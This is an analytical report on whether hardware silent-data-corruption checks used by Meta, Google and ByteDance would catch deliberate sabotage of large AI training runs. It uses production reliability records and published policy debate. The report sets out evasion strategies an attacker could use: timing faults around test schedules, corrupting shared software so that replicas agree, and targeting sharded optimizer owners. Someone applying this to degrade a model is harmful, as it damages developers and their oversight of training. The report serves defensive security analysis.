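# Whether checks for silent hardware errors would catch deliberate sabotage of an AI training run

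## What the checks were built for and what an attacker changes

Silent data corruption (SDC) occurs when hardware produces a wrong result, such as an incorrect product of two numbers, without signaling an error. Companies that train large AI models regularly encounter these errors because they run thousands or tens of thousands of chips together for weeks or months. In response, they have built checks that periodically test hardware, compare machines that should agree, repeat suspicious stretches of training, and monitor the run's overall health. All of these checks were built to catch accidental errors from chips that left the factory with a flaw or wore out in use.

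A saboteur could introduce wrong results on purpose and choose them to evade the checks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on national security and AI, treats covert interference with a rival's training as something states can already do. No published study appears to have tested directly whether the existing checks would catch such sabotage, so the evidence has to come from related work, most of it about accidental faults.

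### One training step, and how a cluster divides it

Training adjusts a language model's parameters, the numbers that make it up, in many small steps. Each step starts with a forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of text through the model's layers and compute the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts each next piece of text. In the backward pass, the chips go through the layers in reverse and compute the gradient, which gives how much a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. The cluster averages the gradients from all parts of the batch. An optimizer, a rule that usually also keeps running averages of past gradients, then uses the result to update the parameters, and the next step starts from the updated model.

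The largest models do not fit on one chip, so engineers divide the work in several ways at once. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a model with 405 billion parameters, describes the usual ones. Data parallelism splits each batch among replicas, which are copies of the model that train side by side. Tensor parallelism splits single layers among devices, usually inside one server because those devices need the fastest connections. Pipeline parallelism assigns groups of layers to different devices, which pass their results to the next group. Sharded parallelism spreads the parameters and optimizer state over many devices so that none has to store them all. Meta ran 128 replicas on about 16,000 GPUs, or roughly 128 GPUs per replica. Google took a similar approach with its first Gemini models, dividing the model within "SuperPods" of 4,096 chips and the data across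 them, according to *Gemini* (2023).

Training of this kind is synchronous, which means the replicas combine their gradients at every step before any of them continues. They do this through an all-reduce, which gives each of R replicas the same average, (g₁ + … + g_R)/R. If a fault adds an error e to one replica's gradient, every replica receives the correct average plus e/R. With 128 replicas, the error each one receives is 128 times smaller than the original. All replicas then apply the same wrong update, so comparing their parameters afterwards will show no difference.

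Sharding lets some errors avoid this dilution. Each device updates the slice of parameters it stores and sends that slice to the others, so an error in the update reaches them at full size. This is one reason why a fault in a single node can perturb the global run, as *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes in a study of permanent GPU faults. In an engineering post on hardware reliability, Meta (2025) says that machines exchange a corrupted gradient as if it were correct so long as it stays within numeric bounds, and the run seems to progress while the model fails to improve.

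### How often silent corruption happens

Two older figures are often cited for how frequently silent data corruption (SDC) disrupts training. During 54 days of Llama 3 training, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed six of them, 1.4 percent, to SDC. Google wrote in 2023 that at Gemini's scale it could expect SDC events to affect training every week or two.

Newer records are similar. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, describe AEGIS, a detection system that ByteDance ran during 35 million GPU-hours of its own training. It found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. If Llama 3 used all 16,000 of its GPUs throughout the 54 days, its rate was one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. Part of the difference may come from how incidents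 were counted, since Meta's table covers only events that interrupted the job, while AEGIS checked for corruption during training. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives figures per step. Google repeated about 0.25 percent of steps because it suspected corruption, and 6 percent of those repeats involved actual hardware corruption, which is roughly one in every 6,700 training steps.

All these numbers count only corruption that somebody found. Lei and colleagues report that after they deployed AEGIS, other methods found only one more case in their training jobs. That is some reassurance about accidental errors, but none about errors that someone designed to evade detection.

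The damage from SDC varies widely. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service because of SDC, and compared them with healthy machines. The disturbances to gradients were mostly small, but some models ended up with different weights and some runs had loss spikes. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found that local faults could cause anything from brief spikes to lasting divergence of the parameters, and that some SDC behaves like harmless numerical noise.

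### The checks

Fleet screening means running hardware tests with known answers on every machine an operator owns. Meta tests machines during maintenance, which covers its fleet every 45 to 60 days. It also runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside live work, which cover the fleet in days.

Replica comparison runs the same batch on two replicas and checks that they produce the same bits, usually by comparing fingerprints, which are short values computed from large arrays. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance system that splits the cluster into two halves for this comparison once engineers have noticed an anomaly.

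Deterministic replay reruns a stretch of training under conditions where healthy hardware gives the same result bit for bit. When training Gemini 2.5, Google immediately replayed any step with suspicious metrics and compared checksums from each device to find the faulty one.

Arithmetic checks test identities that a correct calculation must satisfy. For example, the row sums of a matrix product AB should equal A multiplied by the row sums of B. Multiplying A by those sums takes much less computation than repeating the product, and a mismatch beyond rounding error points to a fault.

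Training-health monitoring tracks the loss, gradient size, invalid numbers and test scores during the run. Altenbernd and colleagues built a lightweight version that flags potentially harmful updates and recomputes the latest step, and tested it on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

In production, one of these families of checks often triggers another. Google's replay starts from suspicious metrics, and ByteDance's two-half comparison starts from an anomaly in the run. An error that never looks suspicious therefore never reaches the precise bit-level check that would have exposed it. Some checks run without needing an alarm first. AEGIS checks selected calculations continuously, and Meta's post lists a method in which spare "shadow" machines repeat training steps at random iterations. Meta notes that the shadow method requires large changes to the training algorithm and extra infrastructure.

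### What accidental faults have in common

Accidental faults are rare. Meta puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices. That is far above the one per million it gives for older radiation-type errors, but low enough that an engineer can treat most of the cluster as a reliable reference and closely inspect only the exceptions.

Silent hardware errors are also independent or nearly independent between machines, because a worn circuit in one GPU does not make its neighbour fail. Zheng and colleagues found that defects appeared at scattered times: a quarter during testing before deployment, a quarter within the next two months, a tenth within six months, and 40 percent around a year after deployment.

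Accidental faults arise without regard to the test schedule. All the faults that Lei and colleagues detected recurred on the same devices, and Zheng and colleagues report that a defective GPU's error rate typically climbs over time, so a periodic test that misses a bad chip one month may catch it later. Accidental faults are less independent of a test's content than of its timing. On one GPU that Lei and colleagues examined, errors appeared only when the inputs fell within certain numerical ranges. Such dependence helps explain why synthetic stress tests missed more than 60 percent of ByteDance's defective GPUs.

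Finally, accidental faults are unlikely to repeat identically in two places, which matters more for comparing replicas than whether the faults are independent. If one in a thousand devices is defective, as Meta's figure suggests, a replica of 128 GPUs has about a 12 percent chance of containing at least one, and two replicas both contain one about 1.4 percent of the time. Even then, a comparison would show a mismatch unless both defects produced the same wrong bits in the same number at the same step. When Lei and colleagues re-ran one faulty multiplication some 920,000 times, the GPU's errors took three forms (a value near zero, a large value with the wrong sign, and infinity). A second defective GPU would have to produce the same one at the same moment for the comparison to miss it.

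### Four levels of access

How many of these regularities still hold depends on what the attacker can access. The table gives the reasoning for an adaptive attacker, who knows which checks are in use and chooses errors to avoid them.

| Attacker's access | Rare | Independent between machines | Without regard to test schedule | Not identical in two places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inducing faults on one device | Attacker sets the rate | Holds | Fails if the attacker can tell when tests run | Holds |
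| Controlling one host | Attacker sets the rate | Holds between hosts | Fails | Holds between hosts |
| Controlling software shared by all hosts | Attacker sets the rate | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Insider who knows the checks | Attacker can stay just under the alarm limits | Fails if the insider can change shared code | Fails, even for surprise tests if the insider can see the plan | Fails if the insider can change shared code |

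An attacker who can only induce faults on one device probably has little control over which wrong value it produces. The device behaves like an ordinary defective chip, and anyone who examined the affected step could expose the fault by comparing results before the gradients are combined or by replaying the step on other hardware. The attacker's advantage is control over when the fault occurs. Operators confirm that a GPU is bad by making it fail again, so if the attacker stops the fault before they test, the GPU will pass and the original error will remain unexplained.

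An attacker who controls one host, a server with its devices, can do more, because the host runs the hardware tests and reports the results. In distributed computing, such a host is called a Byzantine worker, a participant that may send any value, including a maliciously chosen one. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* notes that large runs commonly set tensor parallelism to the number of accelerators in one node, so a single host may well hold every device that shares the work of a given layer. Its own fingerprints are then worthless as evidence. Honest replicas elsewhere still compute the right answer, so a comparison on the same batch remains sound if an honest machine takes the fingerprint from the data the suspect host actually sent.

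An attacker who alters the software that all hosts share (the compiler, the communication library, the training framework) can put the same error into every copy, which is called common-mode corruption. The replicas then agree with one another, and deterministic replay on healthy chips with the same altered software reproduces the same wrong bits and appears to confirm them. In Gemini 2.5's training, a single program coordinated all the accelerators and could also monitor training metrics and trace SDC to its source. This design is a strength against accidental errors, and Google credits it with making detection simple to build. It would offer little protection against someone who had altered the controlling program, because the checks would depend on that program.

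The insider's advantage is knowledge, which an attacker can combine with any of the other kinds of access. An insider may know the alarm limits, which calculations have sensors on them and how engineers choose steps for replay, and may have helped decide them. Outsiders can also learn a fair amount from what companies have published. Meta has described how long its maintenance tests take to cover the fleet, Google has described what triggers a replay, and ByteDance has described how its sensors work in general terms. These publications don't give the exact limits for a particular run, but it would be unwise to assume the design of the checks is secret.

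### A worse model, a delay, or a loss of trust

An attacker may want a worse final model, either in general or in some particular ability. This aim requires the most stealth, since the developer has to finish the run and accept the result. It also requires lasting damage. *TrainSDC* (2026), a study of how to limit SDC during training, points out that a large immediate deviation is not necessarily the most harmful, because some errors fade as training proceeds while others bias later updates and leave permanent damage. The different weights that Ma and colleagues observed are also not necessarily worse, and a saboteur who pushes a run to another solution of equal quality has not achieved this aim.

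Delaying a project is easier, and the checks can help an attacker do it. An attacker who only wants delay does not need to evade detection if each alarm takes a lot of time or computing to resolve. Zheng and colleagues describe ten runs that ByteDance started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model) on the same cluster. The loss spiked in the first two runs but not in the next two, then spiked again in later runs at different steps, and the engineers halted training to look for a faulty GPU. Zheng and colleagues also report that engineers often lose days or weeks looking for software bugs that do not exist. By their estimate, using the standard replay method to find one GPU that errs in 0.01 percent of replays would take almost as much computing as three full training runs, so they built a faster method.

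An attacker who only wants the developer to lose trust in a run needs to do even less. Once the developer learns of tampering, every checkpoint since the earliest possible intrusion is suspect, as are the logs that might have cleared it. After an accidental fault, engineers can remove the GPU and return to a checkpoint from before the fault, but if shared software may have been compromised, they may not know which checkpoints are early enough to be safe. Even perfect detection can leave the developer unable to trust the run, so a high detection rate is only a partial defense against sabotage.

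### The claim that hackers could quietly degrade a run

Hendrycks and colleagues put covert sabotage near the bottom of a ladder of measures that a state might take against a rival's AI project. They write that insiders could tamper with model weights or training data, and that hackers could "quietly degrade the training process" so that the finished model performs poorly. They compare this to Stuxnet, the malware aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment. The targets they name include gradients and the software that handles faulty GPUs, which are part of the machinery described above. They also argue that training runs are non-deterministic and hard to predict even without bugs, and that this makes many cyberattacks easier to hide.

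The paper argues from analogy and general reasoning and reports no experiment on a training run. Its point about non-determinism is also weaker than it looks. In 2023 Google described its Gemini infrastructure as fully deterministic, and Zheng and colleagues measured no loss of speed from deterministic training at ByteDance, with step times within 0.01 percent. A developer who trains this way can repeat any step and expect identical bits. Sabotage can still go unnoticed if nobody repeats the step, or if the altered software also runs in the repeat. Determinism also does not make the outcome of training predictable, so it cannot show a developer how good the model should have been.

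The strongest doubt that sabotage could stay hidden comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit. *Refining MAIM* (2025), its reply named after the paper's acronym for mutual sabotage, observes that developers track model performance closely during pre-training, the long main phase of training, so interference would plausibly show well before the end. Even if developers missed it for a while, they could restart or return to the last good state. On this view, the victim would lose only some progress.

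MIRI's argument is a good objection to any attack that visibly changes the curves, but it is less clear how far it applies to other attacks. Lei and colleagues warn that ordinary fluctuation can mask SDC in the loss, and that most of the incidents they recorded raised no alarm in the training framework. Meta writes that the effects of corrupted gradients can take weeks or months to observe. Both are describing accidental faults. Going back to the last good state also requires knowing which state was good and removing the cause, or the damage will begin again after the restart. The argument does limit what an attacker can expect from a detected attack, and MIRI concedes the delay.

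Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, are doubtful for other reasons. They call such attacks "theoretical and not guaranteed to succeed", and note that cyberattacks alone may not stop a project and that developers could move training to other facilities. Moving helps mainly against attacks on buildings and equipment, since a corrupted checkpoint or an altered library would still be corrupted or altered at the new site. A commenter on their essay replied that states could severely disrupt all current large-scale development. That claim is about delay and doesn't address whether a developer would finish a degraded run without noticing.

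Another MIRI publication, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), lists as open research questions which methods countries might use to sabotage each other's AI projects and how well those methods would work. Barnett and Scher also ask whether repeated sabotage is viable, since each side strengthens its defences and uses up its existing methods, and might eventually have none that still work.

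## Production records of periodic hardware testing

Meta has screened its fleet for silent data corruption since 2019 and has published figures on how much its tests catch and how long they take. ByteDance's records from 2026 cover fewer machines, but they are the GPUs that train large language models. Both sets of records are relevant to sabotage because they describe faults that can corrupt a training run and still pass a hardware test.

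### How Meta looks for bad chips

*Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) describes several rounds of testing before new servers enter use. The firm assembling the racks tests them for a few days to a week, then the data center runs burn-in tests for a few hours to a couple of days. Operators used to stop there and rely on the hardware to report later faults. Silent corruption produces no such reports, so Meta added three systems that keep checking for it.

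Meta tests its servers during maintenance with a system called Fleetscanner. When a server is due for a repair, a firmware upgrade or a new operating system, Meta first moves its workload elsewhere. Fleetscanner then runs calculations with known answers and sends any machine that returns a wrong answer to a quarantine pool. These tests can last minutes and be as intrusive as the engineers like, but a server isn't tested again until its next maintenance. Meta (2022) put the average time between tests at 180 days, and the company has since cut it to between 45 and 60. Meta concedes that Fleetscanner may still be too slow for some faults.

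Ripple runs tests alongside live work. Dixit and colleagues count about 2.5 billion Ripple tests a month, which take some 100 million seconds of machine time, or 40 milliseconds each. For one family of CPU defects, they report that Fleetscanner found 93 percent of the faulty machines that either system found, and Ripple found 77 percent. Both could find 70 percent, which took Ripple about 15 days and Fleetscanner five to six months. Another 23 percent turned up only in Fleetscanner's longer tests. The last 7 percent turned up only in Ripple, because triggering the fault required frequent switching between tests and normal work. These percentages cover only the faults Meta detected, so they exclude any bad CPU that passed both tests.

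Hardware Sentinel analyzes exceptions, the errors that software raises when something goes wrong, instead of running tests. It looks for exceptions that point to a particular processor core. Meta reports that it outperforms the testing-based methods by 41 percent. When Zheng and colleagues applied the approach to ByteDance's GPUs, it covered only 17.5 percent of the known defective devices. They write that by the time a GPU's logs showed anything odd, it was too late. The method also misses errors that produce a wrong but plausible number, because these raise no exception. A saboteur who wanted the run to finish would prefer errors of that kind.

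Meta also checks hosts just before a training job begins. *Resilient AI*, a set of slides by Rabinovitsj on Meta's systems, lists these checks as a count of the visible GPUs, a basic communication test and a simple training test with a known good result.

### What ByteDance's tests missed

Zheng and colleagues tried several offline tests on GPUs that ByteDance had confirmed as defective. GPU-Burn, a synthetic stress test, detected 20 percent of them, and the hardware tools detected 30 percent. PEPPA-X, which searches for the inputs most likely to expose an error, detected the most, at 37.5 percent. These percentages fit whole numbers out of 40, the number of defective GPUs that ByteDance's replica comparison had identified by then. If those were the GPUs tested, the sample excluded any defective GPU that the comparison missed.

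Stricter testing before deployment would still have missed three quarters of the defects, because they emerged only later. The vendor's analysis suggests that heavy computation slowly changes the resistance of the circuits until they produce wrong results. Dixit and colleagues saw the same kind of decline in one device at Meta, which passed the same daily sequence of calculations for six months before it failed.

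Finding a bad machine can be slow even when engineers know there is one. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an error that depended on the type of data and took more than eight hours of offline stress testing to locate. In another case, two machines with defective GPU cores made a job hang, and establishing the cause took several days of background testing.

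### Why vendor diagnostics scored 70 percent and then 25

Wan and colleagues describe ByteRobust, the system ByteDance uses to keep large runs going. They put the share of faulty devices that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool, EUD, flags in production at 70 percent. A year later, Lei and colleagues ran vendor diagnostics on eight machines that had shown silent corruption. The tests took hours and flagged two of them.

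Lei and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to pre-screening. All eight machines had passed strict stress tests before ByteDance let them into the training cluster, so machines with easily detected faults had already been removed. Repeating a test on machines that passed it would find nothing if the chips had not changed and the test always gave the same result on an unchanged chip. Presumably the test found two of the eight because those chips had worn further, or because their errors come and go. One of the two had a matrix multiplication fault that every method in the comparison caught.

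Chance is a weak explanation for this result. If the true recall were 70 percent, a result of two in eight or lower would occur only about 1 percent of the time. But eight machines are far too few to estimate recall precisely, and the result is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 3 to 65 percent. The 70 percent figure was also reported without the number of GPUs it was based on.

Both numbers can be right, since one covers faulty machines in general and the other covers only those that had already passed pre-screening. The lower number is the better guide to sabotage, because an adaptive attacker would test faults in advance and introduce only those that pass. Even 25 percent may be too high for sabotage, since a deliberate fault doesn't have to worsen after passing, as an accidental one can.

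### Why a faulty chip passes

Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs and recorded the kernel, a routine that carries out one operation, in which each error first appeared. It was ordinary matrix multiplication on four GPUs and FlashAttention, a fast routine for the part of a language model that relates words to one another, on three. The other errors first appeared in normalization, averaging, moving data and elsewhere. A stress test that only multiplies matrices may never trigger most of these errors.

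The number format used in a test also affects which faults it catches. All four GPUs with matrix multiplication faults failed in other formats, such as 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, but gave correct answers in both 16-bit formats tested. One of these was bfloat16, which training commonly uses for matrix multiplication, so a matrix test in bfloat16 alone would have missed all four faulty GPUs.

Whether a fault appears can also depend on the input values, as with the ByteDance GPU that failed only within certain numerical ranges. Dixit and colleagues illustrate this with a processor that multiplies 3 by 5 correctly but gets 10 for 3 times 4, so only a test of that exact product would reveal the fault. Testing every product is infeasible, because two 32-bit inputs have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible combinations, and a machine checking a billion a second would need about 585 years. Voltage, clock frequency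 and temperature also affect whether a fault appears.

Some faults are also very rare. Zheng and colleagues replayed the workload that had raised the original alarm and found that the GPUs' error rates ranged from every replay down to one in 10⁸. If an error occurs with probability p each time, n repetitions catch it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At one in 10⁸, a million repetitions have about a 1 percent chance of catching it, and a 95 percent chance takes 300 million. Zheng and colleagues conclude that passing a fixed-length stress test is not a reliable reason to accept a GPU. The chips' own readings of memory error counts, temperatures and clock speeds also looked the same on defective GPUs as on healthy ones.

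A faulty GPU may also recover temporarily. Lei and colleagues rebooted one that the diagnostic tool had flagged for a memory fault, and it then passed every offline test, but the corruption returned a month later. Fleetscanner does much of its work around reboots and upgrades, so if such recoveries are common, it may often test faulty machines while they are working correctly. One case isn't enough to show how common they are. Lei and colleagues also had a GPU that triggered six monitoring warnings within a month, but none of their offline tools could reproduce a fault on it.

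### From accidental escapes to deliberate ones

An accidental fault that appears only under the real workload can pass screening, so a deliberate one could too. The production records provide little evidence of how easily an attacker could create such a fault. An attacker who can only disturb a single chip has little control over the error, but one who controls the host's software can make the error depend on anything the software can observe, including whether a test is running. In the second case the chip is healthy, so a hardware test is correct to pass it.

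A GPU that errs in one replay out of 10⁸ would pass most tests, but it would be nearly useless to a saboteur who wants a worse model. If each replay stands for one training step, the GPU has about a 1 percent chance of causing any error in a million steps. Faults that occur often during training but rarely or never during tests are more worrying. ByteDance's value-dependent GPU had a mild version of that property by accident. An attacker would need a strong version, and would still have to get the resulting errors past the checks on the run itself.

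Like the incident counts, these records include only detected faults. Of the 23 GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, 13 were found because they disrupted training and ten because they failed numerical checks in offline tests. Neither company identified any of its recorded faults as malicious, so the recall figures don't measure how well the tests detect sabotage.

Routine failure handling might also mistake a deliberate fault for a temporary problem. Wan and colleagues explain that when a job fails and every hardware and network test passes, ByteRobust treats the cause as temporary, such as a network link that dropped for a moment, and restarts the job. Across 19 large training jobs, these restarts resolved 22.7 percent of failures. Almost all of those failures surely did have temporary causes, but a deliberate fault that stopped before the tests ran would look the same.

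### How long a fault can last between tests

Suppose Fleetscanner tests a machine every 45 to 60 days and always catches a fault that is present. A fault that appears at a random time would go undetected for about 22 to 30 days on average. An attacker who knows the schedule could introduce a fault just after a test, and it would go undetected for the full 45 to 60 days, twice the average for a random fault.

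Real tests miss some faults, which changes the comparison between a fault that starts at a random moment and one that starts just after a test. If tests are T days apart and each has an independent chance r of catching the fault, the first lasts T/2 + T(1/r − 1) days on average and the second lasts an average of T/r days.

| Chance that each test catches the fault | Starts at a random moment | Starts just after a test |
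|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22–30 days | 45–60 days |
| 70% | 42–56 days | 64–86 days |
| 25% | 158–210 days | 180–240 days |

The table takes its test intervals from Meta and its two lower recall figures from ByteDance, so it is an illustration, not a forecast for either company. At 25 percent recall, an attacker with good timing adds only 22 to 30 days to an exposure that already lasts five months or more, so weak tests help the attacker more than knowing the test schedule does. The table also assumes that each test has an independent chance of catching the fault. This overstates how well the tests work, because a test that never creates the conditions that trigger the fault will miss it every time.

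Llama 3's main training records covered 54 days. If Fleetscanner tested machines every 60 days, a fault introduced just after a test could last all 54 days without another test. With tests every 45 days, the affected machine would be tested once during that period.

Uneven schedules delay detection. Dixit and colleagues note that some machines are tested far more than others because testing follows maintenance. If the gaps between tests alternate between 20 and 85 days, a fault that begins at a random time goes about 36 days on average before the next test, because it is more likely to begin during a long gap. If every gap were 52.5 days, which is the average of the two, the figure would be about 26 days. An attacker with access to the maintenance plan could choose a machine with a long gap ahead.

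Ripple shortens the wait to days for any fault that its brief tests can trigger, but it uses very little of each machine's time. Meta has millions of machines, so Ripple's 100 million seconds of testing a month come to at most about 100 seconds per machine, or 0.004 percent of the month. An attacker who could tell when Ripple was running could suppress the fault for those seconds and lose almost nothing.

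Checks before a job starts may happen even more often. The Llama 3 run had an unexpected interruption about every three hours, and if each restart triggered new host checks, every machine would run a short training test several times a day. These tests are also the easiest to anticipate, because they run when a job is about to start. Meta says a similar check, which trains a known model for a few iterations, helps verify failures that don't depend on the data.

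### Surprise tests and tests that resemble training

If tests run on a fixed schedule, an attacker can start just after one test, stop before the next, and resume afterwards. Screening will then never find the fault, however good its tests are. Testing at random times removes this option.

Suppose an operator keeps the same average interval but gives each machine the same chance of a test every day, between 1.7 and 2.2 percent. Over a 54-day run, a machine then has a 59 to 70 percent chance of at least one test. If each test catches the fault a quarter of the time, the chance of detection is 20 to 26 percent. If an attack needs faults on ten machines and the tests are independent, the chance of catching at least one fault is about 89 to 95 percent.

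With fully random timing, the average delay between an accidental fault and the next test is a full average interval, compared with half an interval on a fixed schedule. The operator therefore has to test about twice as often to find worn chips as quickly. Random timing also achieves little if the attacker can see a test begin. Fleetscanner tests machines after Meta has cleared them of their normal work, which anyone in control of the host would notice. Meta randomizes the inputs to its tests but describes Ripple's cadence as predetermined for each service.

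More frequent testing is practical up to a point. An eight-hour test of every GPU once in 45 days would take about 0.7 percent of a cluster's time, while the same test every day would take a third. The tests can also cause problems. Wan and colleagues traced one training slowdown to EUD, which had removed a limit on the GPUs' clock frequency that engineers had set on purpose.

A test built from the production workload is harder for an attacker to recognize and is also better at finding accidental faults. The ten GPUs that Zheng and colleagues report from offline testing all failed while running workloads taken from production. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping the exact stretch of training that raised an alarm and using it to confirm rare faults. They decided against diagnosing with a smaller model because it would lose the kernels, values and order of communication that trigger the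 faults. Error rates fell when they added heavy instrumentation to two of the defective GPUs, so too much measurement can make such a test less sensitive.

ByteDance has also built a suite called MiniGPT, which runs repeatable workloads to check individual machines. In one such test, Wan and colleagues have every machine load the same weights into a model with the same structure as the one in training. Each machine performs one training step on a fixed input, and the engineers compare the results bit for bit. This covers many more kernels than a matrix stress test does, but Lei and colleagues warn that even a test matched to the structure of the real job can't cover every input. An attacker can also learn a fixed input. Drawing the batch at random from recent training data would make the test harder to predict, but engineers would then have no stored answer to check against and would have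 to trust the other machines' results.

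## Comparing replicas, and the parts of a run that have no replica

Nobody knows in advance what a training step should produce, so many checks during a run compare results from different machines. Data parallelism seems to provide copies to compare without extra computation. A run with 128 replicas has 128 copies of the model, and healthy copies should have bit-for-bit identical parameters after every step. How much a comparison reveals depends on when in the step it happens and which parts of the model actually have more than one copy.

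### What matching checksums establish

Suppose four replicas are training a parameter whose value is 5.00, and each would compute a gradient of 1.0 on healthy hardware. A fault in the fourth replica makes its gradient 1.4. The all-reduce adds the four gradients and divides by four, so every replica receives 1.1 instead of 1.0. If the optimizer subtracts a tenth of the gradient, all four replicas change the parameter to 4.89 instead of 4.90. The replicas' checksums agree for both the averaged gradient and the new parameter.

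Matching checksums show that the replicas received the same average and did the same thing with it. The checksums would differ if the fourth replica received 1.1 but stored 4.88 because of a faulty subtraction, or if the all-reduce delivered different results to different machines. They would also differ if a program left out the all-reduce, an example *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives, because the replicas would diverge. Comparing checksums can't detect errors made before the averaging.

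Comparing gradients before the all-reduce does not help in ordinary training. The replicas work on different data, so their gradients differ even when every chip is working correctly. A set such as 0.7, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.4 may contain no error. Robust aggregation can limit the influence of the 1.4, but it does not show whether the value is wrong. An attacker who controls one host can therefore avoid a parameter check by altering the gradient before the all-reduce and nothing after it.

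An accident in the training of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, shows why the check is still worth having. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to an optimizer bug that limited the size of some gradients on only the first GPU of a group. Weights that should have stayed identical across the group drifted apart for ten days, while loss and accuracy looked normal. The developers noticed only because they were investigating another error, and they needed nine more days to merge the copies and limit the damage. When Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the copies after 4,000 steps raised the test loss by almost 5 percent. Nobody was routinely comparing the copies during BLOOM's training, which would have exposed the drift early.

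### Layouts that leave fewer copies

Each device in a tensor-parallel group multiplies the input by its own slice of a layer's weights, and in many layers the group then sums the partial results. If one partial result is wrong, every device receives the same wrong total, much as in the gradient example. No other device in the group computes that partial result, so there is nothing to compare it with.

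Jiang, Zhou and colleagues explain that Megatron, a widely used training library, puts a full copy of the small LayerNorm layers, which rescale values between the larger layers, on every device in a tensor-parallel group. These were the weights whose copies drifted apart in BLOOM. Comparing copies within the group checks only these layers, which hold less than 1 percent of the model's weights.

Pipeline parallelism leaves even less to compare, because each stage holds different layers and most layers have no second copy in the pipeline. The main exception is a layer that the model uses twice. Many models use the same table of word vectors for input and output, so the first and last stages may each hold a copy. Megatron combines the gradients of such "tied" layers across stages, according to NVIDIA's *distributed package* documentation.

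Sharding removes copies that data parallelism would otherwise provide. Megatron can replace the all-reduce with a reduce-scatter, which gives each device the averaged gradient for only one slice of the parameters. Each device may be the only one that holds the optimizer state for its slice, so no other device computes that update. If the device in the example above correctly receives the averaged gradient of 1.0 but computes 4.80 instead of 4.90, every replica gets 4.80 and the checksums match.

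A parameter check on a sharded run therefore misses errors in the optimizer step as well as errors before the averaging, and mainly shows whether the parameters arrived intact. The tool built by Jiang, Fu and colleagues likewise requires averaged gradients to match across replicas only when ZeRO, a common form of sharding, is off. For a saboteur, the owner of a slice is a better target than an ordinary replica, because averaging does not dilute an error in the owner's optimizer step.

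Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a small component called a router sends each piece of text to a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. Different devices hold different experts, so no device in the group can confirm another's work. Zheng and colleagues also found at ByteDance that modern systems often fuse an expert's computation and the communication around it into a single routine, so the values passed between them are never exposed for a checking tool to fingerprint.

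Large runs combine these layouts, and most of the remaining copies are in other replicas. The table assumes 128 replicas of 128 GPUs each, about the scale of Llama 3, with every layer split among eight GPUs. In the sharded case, the replicas divide the optimizer state among themselves, but each keeps a full copy of the parameters.

| Part of the run | Copies without sharding | Copies with sharded optimizer state |
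|---|---|---|
| One slice of a large layer's weights | 128, each updated separately | 128, all sent by one owner |
| LayerNorm weights | 1,024, each updated separately | 1,024, sent by eight owners |
| Optimizer state for one slice of a large layer | 128 | 1 |
| Gradient of that slice for one batch, before averaging | 1 | 1 |

Experts usually have fewer copies than other layers. If a developer spreads each full set of experts over eight of the 128 replicas, each expert has 16 copies. If a set covers all 128, each expert has only one copy.

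The last row of the table matters most for sabotage. However many copies of the weights exist, each batch normally passes through the model once, and no other machine calculates the same gradient. A partial exception is that many systems save memory by discarding intermediate values after the forward pass and calculating them again in the backward pass. In AEGIS, Lei and colleagues compare fingerprints of the two results. The second result takes almost no extra computation and needs no other machine, but it comes from the same device running the same software. The accidental faults that Lei and colleagues saw were intermittent, so a faulty chip had a good chance of giving two different answers, but an attacker who controls the host's software could make the same error both times, and the fingerprints would match.

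### Giving two halves of the cluster the same data

SDCHunter, the ByteDance system that Zheng and colleagues built, creates the missing copies. When a job shows an anomaly, such as a loss that falls less than expected or an array of the wrong shape, SDCHunter returns to a recent checkpoint and splits the replicas into two halves that process the same batches of data. With the random choices and the order of arithmetic fixed, both halves should produce the same bits, so a mismatch points to faulty hardware. In the earlier example, SDCHunter would compare the 1.4 with a 1.0 computed from the same data, before any averaging between the halves.

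SDCHunter takes its fingerprints where one pipeline stage passes results to the next. A mismatch identifies the replica and stage where the results diverged. The operators remove the corresponding machines and restart the job from the latest verified checkpoint. SDCHunter then repeats the problem step on the suspect group and a healthy one, fingerprinting every intermediate array to find the first that differs and the GPU that produced it.

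The method also seems to cover many of the errors that sharding hides. If each half runs its own optimizer, each half holds a copy of every slice of optimizer state during the comparison. An error in updating one copy would change the weights in that half, and the fingerprints should differ on the next step.

Zheng and colleagues compared the cost of taking fingerprints at different levels of detail:

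| Where the system takes fingerprints | Added running time | Coverage | What it can locate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication boundaries | 4.3% | 5.65% | The faulty GPU |
| Every layer | 36.6% | 22.6% | The GPU and, in part, the kernel |
| Every kernel | 683.9% | 73.8% | The GPU, the kernel and the array |

The coverage column more plausibly shows the share of the computation that the system inspects directly at each level than the share of errors that each level catches, which would not fit the other results. In tests, SDCHunter caught 91 percent of artificial faults, after three steps on average, although it fingerprints only communication boundaries during the first phase. An error inside a layer usually changes what the layer passes on, so a fingerprint further along can catch it without showing where it began.

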